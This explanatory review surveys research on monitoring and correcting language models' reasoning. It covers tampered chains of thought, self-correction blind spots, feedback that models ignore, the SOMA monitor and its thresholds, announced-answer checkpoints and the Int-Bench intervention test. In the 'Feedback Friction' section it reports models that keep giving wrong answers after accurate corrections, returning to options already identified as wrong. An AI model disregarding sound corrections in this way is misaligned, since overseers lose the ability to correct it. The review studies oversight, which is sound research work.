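| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3% | 90.7% | 94.6% | 92.0% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 67.7% | 66.9% | 82.7% |
| Closing nested brackets | 17.1% | 44.3% | 66.7% | 88.7% |
| Sorting words alphabetically | 35.0% | 44.3% | 53.2% | 64.3% |

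The improvement in arithmetic is large whichever GPT-4 figure we use, even though GPT-4 had three worked examples to follow and the reasoning models had none. On shuffled objects, GPT-4 did nearly as well as o3 when it reasoned about each step. On word sorting, o3 still missed more than a third of the errors, but it dates from 2025 and newer models may do better.

Training to reason may not explain the whole improvement. Von Recum and colleagues also tested reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Qwen3-30B. The two did about equally well on arithmetic (76.4% and 76.0%), but the reasoning version was far better at word sorting (50.8% against 2.8%).

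PaLM 2 wrote all the chains, so these scores measure how well a model checks another model's finished work, which is the overseer's job. A model repairing its own reasoning has to detect the error while still writing.

### Changing a chain partway through

In their main experiment, von Recum and colleagues tampered with models' chains of thought and let the models continue. They used nine open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and only problems that all nine had solved: 600 in competition mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic. They cut each chain about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through and made one of seven changes. The model that had written the chain then finished it eight times. The experiment produced about 2.9 million chains.

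| Change | What the researchers did | Average change in length | Change for the median model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step | Added a correct step by another model | +50% | +6% |
| Paraphrase | Reworded the whole prefix | +28% | −37% |
| Random characters | Made the last step unreadable | +86% | +18% |
| Encyclopedia text | Replaced the last step with unrelated Wikipedia text | +229% | +158% |
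| Wrong step | Added a plausible but wrong step | +58% | +16% |
| False fact | Added an invented mathematical statement | +64% | +20% |
| Unrelated reasoning | Replaced the last step with the start of a chain on another topic | +96% | +35% |

Most models recovered almost completely from most of the changes, meaning that at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. Changes near the start did more damage than later ones. The smallest model recovered least in every case.

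Even repeated errors lowered the stronger models' accuracy only slightly. On logic problems, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps and let the model write a paragraph of its own reasoning after each. QwQ-32B was right 99.8% of the time after one wrong step and 99.1% after five. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 45.6%.

Recovery can make a chain much longer, which takes more compute and time. With Wikipedia text, chains grew by an average of 229%. But one model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, raises all the averages because it wrote about five times as much as before even after a correct step. The median column, which comes from the study's figures for each model, is a better guide to the typical increase. The median increase after a wrong step was about 16%.

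Models often responded to a change by questioning it. After the paragraph of Wikipedia text, one model wrote that the text was about slavery and the Civil War while its own problem was about a two-digit number, then went back to the problem. The researchers used a language model to count how many of the 20 sentences after each change expressed doubt. In unchanged chains, about 15% of sentences did. The share rose sharply after a disruptive change and returned to normal within about five sentences.

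Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. The reworded chains contained fewer phrases such as "wait" or "let me check", and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in under 8% of sentences. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is central to recovery.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. Paraphrasing changed the whole prefix, while the other changes affected only one step. A checking model also flagged 7% of the reworded mathematics chains as no longer matching the originals. Expressions of doubt were only slightly more common in chains that ended correctly. On the logic problems, the researchers also added the word "Wait" after each change. This raised the recovery rate by up to 20.5 percentage points after unrelated reasoning, but by less than one point after a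 wrong step, from which most models already recovered.

Adding "Wait" after a correct step did almost no harm. The recovery rate changed by between −0.04 and +0.57 points, depending on the word's position in the chain. This somewhat supports SOMA's practice of sending a reminder before it takes over, because a needless reminder may do little harm to a strong model working on a problem it can solve.

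The study also found that a good start helps a weak model little. The smallest model recovered from the change on 67.1% of problems when it continued a chain that QwQ-32B had begun, and on 65.3% when it continued its own. When QwQ-32B took over the small model's chain, it recovered on 97.1%. So if a weak model is struggling, handing the rest of the problem to a stronger one may help more than repairing a single step.

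These recovery rates probably overstate how often models repair the errors they make on their own. Every model had already solved every problem, but such errors are probably most common on problems a model finds hard. The wrong steps also came from another model, and the unfamiliar style could make them easier to notice.

### The self-correction blind spot

A model may fail to fix an error because it lacks the knowledge, or because it has the knowledge and doesn't use it. To distinguish the two, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message says that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the model's own answer already contains that claim, and the model has to continue from it. The measure is:

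blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own text ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's text).

A model that fixes 80% of the user's errors but 20% of the identical errors in its own text has a blind spot of 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training. These models were often able to correct the error but continued as though their own text were right.

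Tsui traced this to training data. Ordinary training examples are mostly polished answers, and the typical one contains no phrases such as "wait" or "hold on". Typical examples written by reasoning models contain 30 to 170 such phrases. Training a small model on 5,306 chains that included corrections cut its blind spot by 76%. More than 98% of those chains were not about mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematics problems, so it seems to have learned a general habit of checking.

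Adding "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. It raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 57% to 90%, about the same as that of DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1. Since "Wait" doesn't indicate where the error is or how to fix it, a simple flag may be enough for a model that has the knowledge to correct itself. But every chain in this test contained an error, so the test couldn't show whether the prompt would also make models spoil correct chains. Huang and colleagues found that older models often changed correct answers when asked to reconsider.

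Tsui also looked for the cause inside two small models. Their internal activity differed consistently depending on whether the error was in the user's text or the model's own. Shifting the activity towards the "user" pattern made the models correct more of their own errors. "Wait" barely shifted it in that direction, so it must work through a different mechanism.

A second copy of the same model could therefore catch errors that the first copy overlooks, because the second copy reads the chain as someone else's work. Reasoning models have less to gain from this because their blind spot was small, and in some tests they corrected their own text slightly more often than the user's.

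The results for natural errors are less encouraging. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the same models as if the user had made them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the rest. An overseer is unlikely to help with such errors if it merely asks the model to look again or has the same gaps in its knowledge.

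### Training a model to repair a step

Developers can also train a model to detect and repair wrong steps. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes a two-stage method. The model first learns to prefer a correct next step to an incorrect one. It then receives partial reasoning that ends in an error and learns to prefer repairing the error to building on it.

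In the pencil problem, the prefix would end with "42 ÷ 7 = 7". The training would raise the probability of "Wait, that's wrong: 42 ÷ 7 = 6" relative to "7 + 3 = 10". In one version of the method, a stronger model also explains why the step was wrong.

The researchers trained seven models, using about 10,000 examples for the first stage and 8,416 for the second. Average accuracy over four sets of problems rose by 0.5 to 5.2 percentage points without the explanations and by 1.0 to 5.4 with them. Much of the gain came from the first stage. The full method without explanations scored 0.1 to 2.3 points higher than the first stage alone, and some of that difference could reflect the extra training.

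Gains were generally smaller for newer models, which already corrected themselves more often. So this training seems most useful for models that haven't yet learned to check their work. The models had no help from an overseer in these tests.

### Comments on each step or on the whole answer

Outside feedback can help a model resolve problems that it doesn't fix alone. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared models' revisions with and without such feedback. On natural examples, a large model resolved 70% of the problems alone and 89% with feedback. A small model resolved 26% alone and 53% with feedback.

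The small model gained more percentage points from feedback, but it also had more left to fix. Feedback closed 63% of the large model's remaining gap and 36% of the small model's. A weak model may need help more often but be less able to use it.

In *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen (2026) tested what kind of comment works best. One model wrote a complete solution. A supervisor model then labelled each step as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and explained what to change. The first model rewrote its solution, for up to four rounds. For comparison, the same supervisor instead gave a general reflection of two or three sentences that did not refer to any step.

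| Test | Solver alone | Most common of five answers | General reflection | Comments on each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 92.8% | 89.9% | 86.4% | 94.9% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics | 26.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Competitive programming | not reported | 41.7% | 37.9% | 50.0% |

Comments on each step beat general reflection by 8.5 to 12.1 points. One example suggests why. A solver had counted an item twice in its fifth step. Given a general comment to try another counting approach, it dropped a sound method and made a new mistake. It reached the right answer when given a detailed comment that confirmed the first four steps and said to subtract one.

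However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the comment's form, because the supervisor read the whole solution before commenting on steps but saw only the final answer before writing a general reflection. The comments on steps may have been better simply because the supervisor had more information.

The apparent rise from 26.7% to 90% on AIME also needs caution. Taking the most common of five answers reached 88.9% without a supervisor, which would be very surprising if the solver were normally right only about a quarter of the time. The solver's 26.7% may have been unusually low, or measured under different conditions. With single runs, the differences between 88.9% and 90% on AIME's 30 problems and between 92.8% and 94.9% on the science test are too small to mean much.

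The method also lowered the solver's score, even after the best round of revision, in five of the 11 model pairs Chen tested for which the solver's unaided score was known. One solver fell from 90.2% to 80.0% on AIME with a supervisor that was only slightly better. Another fell from 78.9% to 15.4% on programming, where a supervisor that just reads the code can miss errors that appear only when it runs.

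Chen argues that critique helps most when the supervisor is much more capable than the solver, and reports a correlation of 0.90 between the ability gap and the benefit. The 11 supervisor-solver pairs in the paper's results give a correlation of about 0.64, so the gap helps predict the benefit but leaves much of its variation unexplained. The supervisor always waited for a complete draft, so the results support giving detailed comments but don't show that an overseer should interrupt earlier.

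### Correct feedback that models don't use

Models can still answer incorrectly after receiving a correct explanation. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each problem, with feedback from another model after every wrong attempt. The feedback model had the right answer, and often the full solution, but software masked the final answer in its messages.

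Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. A model's ceiling is the accuracy it would reach if it used all of the feedback successfully. The best models ended 15% to 25% below their estimated ceiling on AIME and 3% to 8% below it on graduate-level science questions.

Jiang and colleagues examined the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 still got wrong. Failure to use clear and accurate feedback accounted for 62.8% to 100% of them, depending on the model and the test. A language model classified the errors, but it agreed with human judges 96% of the time on a sample. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to one or two options already identified as wrong.

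Better feedback still helped. On AIME, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with explanations from a stronger model, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Explanations helped much less with an unusual form of multiplication that used rules from another number system. No model scored above 20% on that task.

The researchers could not find out why models resist feedback. Resistance was no more likely when a model had been confident in its first answer, when the subject was familiar or when the problem needed more steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions. Generating 25 new answers and discarding any that had already proved wrong partly helped. This suggests an overseer shouldn't keep repeating the same correction. If the model makes the same error again, the overseer could return it to an earlier point and have it try a different route.

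These models came out in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may use feedback better. They also had to revise finished answers, with all their earlier attempts still in view. A correction partway through a chain might be easier to use because the model hasn't yet committed to an answer.

### Adding information midway

Wu and colleagues came closer to testing a real interruption by inserting true and necessary information into unfinished chains of reasoning. They altered a problem, let the model start on it and then sent an update that restored the original conditions. In about 80% of the errors that followed an update, the model questioned whether the update was right and failed to use it properly. The researchers call this "self-doubt", although the model is doubting the update.

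The recovery that von Recum and colleagues observed has a drawback, because a model that questions inserted text is harder to correct as well as harder to mislead. Adding a short note in the model's own voice that the user had sent and verified the update solved this on the two easier sets of mathematics problems, but helped less on AIME and programming. The same note would presumably also make a mistaken correction more persuasive, so an overseer should use it only when it has good reason to be certain.

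The effect of timing seems to differ between the two studies. False or irrelevant material did the most damage early in a chain, while true updates did the most damage late. Both results make sense if a model tends to rely on what it has already written. Late in a chain, it has a lot of sound reasoning that can help it reject a false step, but much of that reasoning also depends on the information that a true update would replace.

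That is a reason to deliver some corrections early. But a late correction to one step might be easier for the model to incorporate than a change to the problem itself. Even with late updates, continuing usually took fewer tokens in total than starting again.

Asking a model to hurry also lowered accuracy, by up to 30% on hard problems. More than 90% of the new errors came from "panic", the researchers' term for a model ending its reasoning almost at once. When they forced models to stop and answer, accuracy generally rose with the amount of reasoning already done. An overseer correcting a step should therefore avoid wording that the model could take as a request to finish.

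### Which errors to leave alone

An overseer can usually leave a capable model to fix a mistake it knows enough to recognise. For example, the model can check the wrong division in the pencil problem by multiplying, and such repairs usually make the chain only a little longer. Expressions of doubt cluster in the first few sentences after a disruption, so the overseer could wait about that long and then send a brief reminder if the model hasn't questioned the step. This waiting time is an inference from averages and hasn't been tested.

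The overseer should step in sooner when the model can't find the error by checking its own work. Suppose the model is dividing 42 by 7 because a school has seven pupils, but the school has just enrolled an eighth. Rechecking the division won't reveal that the model should divide by 8. The overseer should give the model the new number before it builds further on the old one, then check that the model has used it.

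An error that the model has already reviewed and kept also needs more than a reminder. The overseer should identify the step and explain what is wrong with it. If the model is weak, the overseer may do better to hand the problem to a stronger one. When the overseer is no better than the model at that kind of problem, it is safer to let the model finish, unless a mistake could cause serious harm. Int-Bench tests how well language models decide whether to intervene by counting how often their interventions help and how often they do harm.

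## How can an overseer tell early that a chain of reasoning is going wrong?

An overseer can rarely tell from one step that a chain of reasoning is going wrong. A decline over several steps is much easier to detect, but by then the model may have built a lot on its error.

### Delay and false alarms

An overseer that interrupts on weaker evidence catches problems earlier but also interrupts more sound chains. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) measures both effects for a detector that looks for where made-up content begins in a text. The measures are the average number of tokens without made-up content that the detector reads before a false alarm, and the average number of tokens between the start of made-up content and the alarm.

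The risk of a false alarm adds up over many checks. For a text of about 120 tokens, a detector that checks every token needs a false-alarm rate of roughly 1 in 10,000 per token to wrongly flag only 1% of sound texts. Even an overseer that reads a 10,000-token chain only every 256 tokens makes 39 checks. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the overseer would wrongly interrupt 32% of sound chains.

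A standard remedy is the cumulative-sum test, introduced in 1954 to detect lasting changes. It adds the evidence for a change and subtracts the evidence against it, keeping the total at or above zero. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, h. A single bad reading therefore has little effect unless others follow.

*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses this test to detect when a model has settled on an answer and can stop. Under the test's standard assumptions, setting h to the natural logarithm of γ guarantees an average of at least γ readings before a false alarm. For γ = 100, h is 4.6, and for γ = 1,000, it is 6.9. If each reading after a real change adds 1 to the total on average, raising h from 4.6 to 6.9 makes false alarms ten times rarer and delays the alarm by only two or three readings. This tradeoff is worse if successive readings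 repeat the same evidence.

### When has a chain gone wrong?

To measure delay, researchers first have to say when the chain went wrong. The first false statement is a poor choice, because the model may correct it. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, use the model's chance of success instead. Let V(k) be the probability that the model reaches the right answer if it continues from step k, and V(0) its chance before it starts. The chain goes wrong at the first step where:

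V(k) ≤ (1 − τ) × V(0).

They set τ to 0.3, so the chain goes wrong when the chance of success first falls at least 30% below its starting value.

Suppose a model starts the pencil problem with a 90% chance of success, which puts the line at 63%. Writing "42 ÷ 7 = 7" crosses the line if the model then succeeds only 30% of the time, but not if it usually checks its divisions and still succeeds 80% of the time. The same mistake can therefore ruin a weak model's chain but not a strong model's.

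Using a fraction of the starting value also adjusts for difficulty. If the rule required a fixed drop of 30 percentage points, a model that began with a 20% chance could never meet it.

Xiong and colleagues estimate V by counting the right answers among eight sampled continuations. If the result is too close to the threshold, they increase the number to 12 and then to 16. They treat a gap of more than one standard error as clear. Five right answers out of 16 give an estimate of 31%, with a standard error of about 12 points, which is clearly below 63%. Nine out of 16 give 56%, which is within one standard error of 63%, so they leave that step out of their training data. One standard error is a lenient standard, so some of their labels are probably wrong.

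They compare each step with the start of the chain because a single step usually changes the chance of success too little to measure. In one chain, the estimated chance of success fell from 89% to 19% without a statistically clear drop at any one step. The average change was about 5 percentage points per step, and detecting a change that small would take roughly 1,600 continuations on each side of the step. Across three models, 16 continuations on each side confirmed only 2.3% to 24.0% of the changes between neighbouring steps. This is a practical difficulty for the progress score that Setlur and colleagues proposed, which rewards each step for how much it changes the chance of success.

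### Rejecting a step before it joins the chain

Sampling up to 16 continuations after every step would be far too slow for live oversight. Xiong and colleagues use the samples only to train a small add-on to the reasoning model, in a method they call Self-Step Rejection. The model writes a step of up to 2,048 tokens, and the add-on scores it. If the score is too low, the model discards the step and tries again from the same point, with at most eight attempts per step and 12 rejections per problem.

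In the training data, the first step to fall below the threshold is labelled bad. The steps after it get no label, because they may be sound apart from relying on the bad one. When the researchers instead labelled every step below the threshold as bad, one model's average accuracy fell from 64.6% to 57.1%.

The table shows average accuracy over five sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Reasoning model | One attempt | Random rejection | Trained rejection | Most common of eight answers |
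|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54.5% | 54.5% | 64.6% | 62.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.1% | 20.9% | 30.5% | 30.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56.7% | 60.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |

Trained rejection used 1.21 to 1.40 times as many tokens as a single attempt, while taking the most common of eight answers used seven to eight times as many. Rejecting steps at random helped only gpt-oss-20b, so most of the gain seems to come from choosing the right steps to reject.

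The add-on for Qwen3-14B rejected 21% of the steps it checked, but the researchers estimated that only about 11% of that model's steps were clearly worse than the best alternative. Many rejections were therefore probably unnecessary. A false alarm does little harm here, though, because the model only has to rewrite one step.

Checking more often removed the benefit. Accuracy was 64% to 65% with steps of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, but about 54.5% with steps of 256 or 512, the same as with no checks. A few hundred tokens may change the chance of success too little for the add-on to judge them. This is evidence against intervening at the first bad sign, at least for an overseer that acts on each reading separately.

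### How SOMA builds up evidence

SOMA also checks about every 256 tokens, but it combines its readings. Its fast model, Jev, reads the task and the recent reasoning, and returns the probability p that a given statement describes them. Qian and colleagues wrote one statement for each of two problems:

- **Overthinking:** the model has reached a final answer and keeps rechecking it without naming a particular concern.
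- **Unanswerable questions:** the model has noticed that information is missing or contradictory but is still trying to produce a definite answer.

Both statements describe behaviour visible in the text, so Jev doesn't have to judge whether the answer is right. They stop being true once the model changes course, so later readings show whether a reminder has worked.

The procedure is:

1. The model writes 256 tokens, continues to the next line break (for at most 128 more tokens) and pauses.
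2. Jev returns p.
3. SOMA converts p into evidence with logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is positive when p is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. It then updates a running total: S = max(0, S + logit(p)).
4. When S first rises above zero, SOMA inserts a reminder and resets S to zero.
5. If S then reaches the threshold h, SOMA takes over. If S falls back to zero first, the episode ends, and the next positive reading brings a new reminder.

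Here is an example with h = 1.5:

| Reading p | Evidence, logit(p) | Total S | What SOMA does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.41 | 0.41 | Inserts a reminder and resets S to 0 |
| 0.7 | +0.85 | 0.85 | Waits |
| 0.4 | −0.41 | 0.44 | Waits |
| 0.8 | +1.39 | 1.83 | Takes over |

If the third reading had been 0.25, S would have dropped to zero. The reading of 0.8 would then have triggered a second reminder instead of a takeover.

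When SOMA takes over because the model is overthinking, it ends the reasoning and has the model write its final answer. When the question is unanswerable, SOMA inserts a fixed statement that the problem can't be answered, and the model adds only the reason.

Adding up the readings treats each one as independent evidence, but only a few hundred of the roughly 2,048 tokens Jev sees at a time are new. In one case, the model was working on a solvable algebra problem that looked as if its multiple-choice options were missing. After the reminder, Jev gave five readings between 0.66 and 0.72. Together they took S to 4.15, past the threshold of 4, and SOMA wrongly refused to answer. That total would mean odds of about 63 to 1 if the readings were independent, but it probably counted much the same moderate doubt five times.

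### Setting the threshold

The formula that links h to the rate of false alarms isn't reliable here because the readings overlap. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) points out that a similar monitor can still be useful without such a guarantee.

Qian and colleagues set h by trial. They ran practice questions with and without interventions and counted the correct answers that SOMA spoiled:

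L(h) = number of questions the model gets right alone but wrong with SOMA at threshold h.

A false refusal counts as a spoiled answer. They tried 12 thresholds from 0.25 to 12 and chose the smallest with the lowest L(h). A smaller threshold saves more tokens, so the rule picks the earliest takeover that does no extra harm. The rule ignores the answers that takeovers rescue, while a threshold that weighed harms against benefits would count them.

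For overthinking, this gave a threshold of h = 0.25 for Qwen3-8B and 1.5 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. For unanswerable questions, the thresholds were 4 and 3, respectively. At h = 0.25, a single reading of 0.57 after the reminder is enough to trigger a takeover, so the behaviour hardly has to persist. The chosen thresholds also spoiled only one to three answers out of 200 practice questions for each problem, so a couple of unlucky questions could have changed which thresholds were chosen.

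One failure shows how much the outcome depends on h. R1-Distill-Llama-8B was looking for the eighth term of a sequence and wrote 81/625 instead of 243/625. It began to recheck, and a reading of 0.62 triggered a reminder. The next reading, 0.85, raised S to 1.73, above the threshold of 1.5, so SOMA ended the reasoning and made the wrong answer final. Without the takeover, the model noticed an inconsistency almost at once and eventually reached the right answer. Jev had described the behaviour correctly, but this recheck was useful.

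With h = 2, SOMA would have waited for another reading, which would have been 0.19 and lowered S to 0.28. The same threshold would still have allowed one of SOMA's best results, in which S reached 2.31 and a takeover cut a correct solution from 21,665 tokens to 1,120. But some useful checks will look just like useless ones, and no threshold can separate them.

### What SOMA achieved

| | Qwen3-8B alone | Qwen3-8B with SOMA | R1-Distill-Llama-8B alone | R1-Distill-Llama-8B with SOMA |
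|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the overthinking tests | 91.0% | 91.3% | 84.4% | 84.8% |
| Change in tokens in those tests | – | −36% | – | −16% |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 70.5% | 87.2% | 38.2% | 59.4% |
| Answerable questions wrongly declined | 2.4% | 8.0% | 2.1% | 4.8% |

SOMA shortened the reasoning without lowering average accuracy. Its results on unanswerable questions are harder to judge, because half the questions in that test were unanswerable. If only 50 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable, then at the rates for Qwen3-8B, SOMA would correctly decline about 8 more of those 50 but wrongly decline about 53 more of the 950 answerable ones.

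Reminders did little for unanswerable questions. In a smaller test, reminders alone raised the share of these questions that Qwen3-8B declined from 72% to 74%, but lowered R1-Distill-Llama-8B's share from 36% to 32%. Takeovers without reminders worked about as well as the full system. The models had usually already identified the missing information, so pointing it out again added little. Reminders were more useful against overthinking. On their own, they cut token use by 16% for Qwen3-8B but only 3% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

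Unlike Self-Step Rejection, SOMA can check often without losing its benefit. In the smaller test, it cut Qwen3-8B's token use by 48% when it checked every 128 tokens, 42% at every 256 and 34% at every 512. Repetition may be easier to recognise in a short stretch of text than a drop in the chance of success.

The evidence is still narrow because Qian and colleagues tested only two models with 8 billion parameters, two behaviours and one monitoring model, mostly on mathematics. The savings count only the reasoning model's tokens, not Jev's work, and the researchers did not measure how much time SOMA added or saved.

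### Announced answers as checkpoints

Another approach is to train the reasoning model to be easier to follow. In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained models to state their best answer at the start of the chain and again whenever it changed. After each stated answer, the model writes a marker meaning "continue" or "stop", which an overseer can replace with the opposite marker.

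In the pencil problem, a model might give a first guess of 8, then 10 after the wrong division, then 9 after checking the division. The overseer would have three places to look, however long the chain was.

To create the training examples, the researchers cut ordinary chains off after each paragraph, had the model answer immediately, and inserted these answers into the chain wherever the answer changed. Prompting alone didn't work, because models tended to stick with an answer once it was in the text. When an untrained model was given a chain with an answer already announced, it repeated that answer 73% of the time, even though the reasoning in the chain led to a different one. The trained models did at least as well as the originals on all three kinds of task, and Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025 rose from 62.5% to 69.2%.

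Cui and colleagues then trained a second model to cut wasted reasoning on AIME problems. It earned a reward for stopping a chain once the right answer had appeared, or as early as possible if the chain would never reach it. Training failed when this overseer had to decide after every paragraph, but worked when it decided only at announced answers.

An overseer that read the full reasoning learned to stop the model just before it would have stopped anyway. One that saw only the sequence of answers and the number of lines between them was better at ending hopeless chains, and removed up to 50% of the wasted tokens. Overseers may therefore be able to recognize a failing chain from the pattern of answers, even when they can't find the faulty step.

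*The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) also looks for signs of failure in the overall course of a chain. Its early warnings worked much better for some models than for others, and it does not report how many of them were false alarms. It also does not compare them with simple signs such as the chain's length, so it's unclear how much the more elaborate signals add.

Once a model has announced an answer, an overseer can stop it more easily than keep it thinking productively. On AIME problems, both models always stopped when the overseer inserted the "stop" marker. After a forced "continue", they announced another answer only about a third of the time. In those cases, Qwen3-8B's answer never changed, and the other model's changed 16% of the time.

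The largest improvement came in Hazardworld, a game in which an agent collects objects on a grid while avoiding a named hazard, such as water. The agent fails if it breaks the safety rule too often. Language-model overseers were poor at telling safe moves from unsafe ones. Their best F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe moves caught with the share of warnings that were correct, was 66% with announced answers and 49% without. Both scores varied widely during training.

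The researchers therefore replaced the language model with a monitor that applied fixed rules and had an F1 score of 99.54%. It recorded each safe move the agent announced while reasoning. If the agent settled on an unsafe move, the monitor substituted the latest safe one, or no move if the agent had not announced a safe one. More than 80% of the chains that ended in an unsafe move had included a safe one earlier. The success rate rose from 46% to 96%.

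This result shows how useful checkpoints can be when an overseer recognises danger almost perfectly. The rules came from records of which moves had been safe in the game, and few real tasks offer anything as clear. The test also had only 30 scenarios. An announced answer gives the overseer a good time to check the reasoning, but the overseer still has to judge whether something is wrong.

### Predicting when a student needs help

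Tutoring software has the same problem when it offers help that a student hasn't requested. *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (Maniktala, Isvik and colleagues, 2020) describes HelpNeed, a predictor built for the logic-proof tutor Deep Thought. Deep Thought corrects invalid steps immediately, so HelpNeed looks for valid but unproductive ones.

The researchers used records from 796 earlier students to estimate how likely each partial proof was to lead to a short solution. They counted a step as efficient if the estimate after it was at least as high as at the start of the problem. Comparing each step with the start predicted test results slightly better than comparing it with the previous step. Xiong and colleagues also chose to compare with the start in their work on language models.

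Under this scheme, a student who takes a single quick, inefficient step doesn't need help, because the step may be a reasonable guess. A second such step in a row is a sign of trouble, and so is an inefficient step that takes unusually long. At the start of each step, HelpNeed predicts whether the step will be unproductive in either of these ways. If so, the tutor suggests a statement to derive next, and the student still has to work out how to derive it.

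In a controlled study, 66 students received these hints and 45 could get help only by asking. On a later test without hints, the first group took 18 minutes on average and the second took 29. The first group's proofs were also more efficient (0.71 compared with 0.59), although that difference is significant only on a one-sided test. The first group had received more than twice as many hints in total, so the study doesn't show that good timing caused the improvement. *Does Knowing When Help Is Needed Improve Subgoal Hint Performance* (Alam, Maniktala and colleagues, 2024) later combined this kind of prediction with hints about intermediate goals, and students with little prior skill wrote shorter proofs on the test.

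The tutor did not act on HelpNeed's predictions for the comparison group, so the researchers could also check how often a hint would have been unnecessary. On steps where these students had no hint, HelpNeed predicted trouble 2,018 times, and 38% of those steps went well anyway. It correctly predicted 79% of the steps that went badly. The researchers had deliberately favoured catching trouble over avoiding false alarms, which is easier to justify when the interruption is a small hint than when it is a takeover.

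HelpNeed became less reliable once the tutor acted on its predictions. It missed trouble on 12.5% of steps in the group that received its hints, compared with 5.6% in the other group. Maniktala and colleagues think this happened because students who followed a hint appeared more skilled than they were, so the software predicted they would manage the next step alone.

In *Enhancing a Student Productivity Model for Adaptive Problem-Solving Assistance*, Maniktala, Chi and Barnes (2022) gave students only half credit for progress made with a hint. If a hinted step raised the value of a partial proof from 81 to 87, the software counted it as 84. They also retrained the predictor on students who had received its hints. In a test of both versions on the same students, these changes together cut the share of steps where the predictor missed trouble from 11.5% to 7.1%.

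In a new study of 73 students, those who received hints from the revised system finished their practice in 64 minutes on average, compared with 90 for the others. They were slightly more accurate on the test but no faster. They also requested hints they didn't seem to need on 5.5% of practice steps, up from about 1% in the earlier study. They may have come to rely on the hints, although the study coincided with the first COVID-19 lockdown.

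An overseer's own corrections could mislead it in the same way, by making a chain look better than the model's unaided reasoning would. SOMA hides its reminders from Jev so that Jev reads only what the model wrote, but the model's text still reflects the reminders. An overseer could use the tutor's solution, which is to give less weight to progress that follows its own corrections.

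## Do language models step in at the right moment?

Most language models step in too early and too often when they watch another model reason, but they hold back if they already know how the chain ends. Some models wait much longer than others before stepping in, and training can change this behaviour.

### How Int-Bench works

Int-Bench, the test by Teo and colleagues, calls the overseer a teacher and the reasoning model a student. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model without reasoning training. It first worked alone on three sets of 500 problems and solved 70.4% of the mathematics problems, 45.2% of the code debugging problems and 14.4% of the brain teasers.

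A teacher then read each chain 50 characters at a time and could interrupt it once with a message. Four models acted as the teacher, three times per problem, for a total of 18,000 episodes. In a second condition, the teacher saw the whole chain and whether the answer was right before deciding whether and where to intervene.

In both conditions, the teachers had the reference solution, which a real overseer seldom has. Int-Bench therefore tests whether a model knows when to help, and depends little on its ability to find errors.

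| | Reading piece by piece | Seeing the whole chain and the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with an intervention | 90% | 54% |
| Average point of intervention | 18% of the chain | 56% of the chain |
| Interventions that turned a wrong answer right | 25.5% | about 31% |
| Interventions that turned a right answer wrong | 5.4% | 1.2% |

The 5.4% figure understates the risk to sound reasoning because it is a share of all interventions, most of which came on problems the student had got wrong. The results for each teacher imply that about 38% of interventions interrupted a chain that would have reached the right answer, and roughly one in seven of those chains then reached a wrong one. Interventions corrected about two in five of the chains that would have failed.

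Teachers with full information interrupted less often than teachers reading piece by piece, but they did not raise overall accuracy more. The rise was about 16 percentage points with full information (0.54 × 0.30) and 18 for piece-by-piece reading (0.90 × 0.20), calculated as the share of episodes with an intervention times the net gain per intervention. The full-information figure is rough because the researchers dropped 23% of those interventions, mostly because they could not match the teacher's chosen point to the text. A teacher with the answer key can therefore interrupt almost every time and still do well on accuracy. An overseer without the key would probably correct fewer wrong answers and turn more right answers into wrong ones.

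Some of these changes may also be due to chance. The student's output varies from run to run, so restarting it from the same points without a message would have turned a few wrong answers right and a few right ones wrong. The study did not run this comparison.

### Differences between teachers

The most and least patient teachers differ greatly, which the averages do not show. The first three columns of figures show how often each teacher, reading piece by piece, interrupted the student on a problem it would have solved.

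| Teacher | Mathematics | Code debugging | Brain teasers | Average characters read before intervening in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74% | 96% | 68% | 402 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 74% | 26% | 761 |

Across all three subjects, GPT-5.2 interrupted the student on 98% of the problems it would have solved, and GPT-OSS-120B did so on 100%. Stepping in early is a reasonable bet on brain teasers, since the student failed 86% of them, but a poor one in mathematics, where the student usually succeeded.

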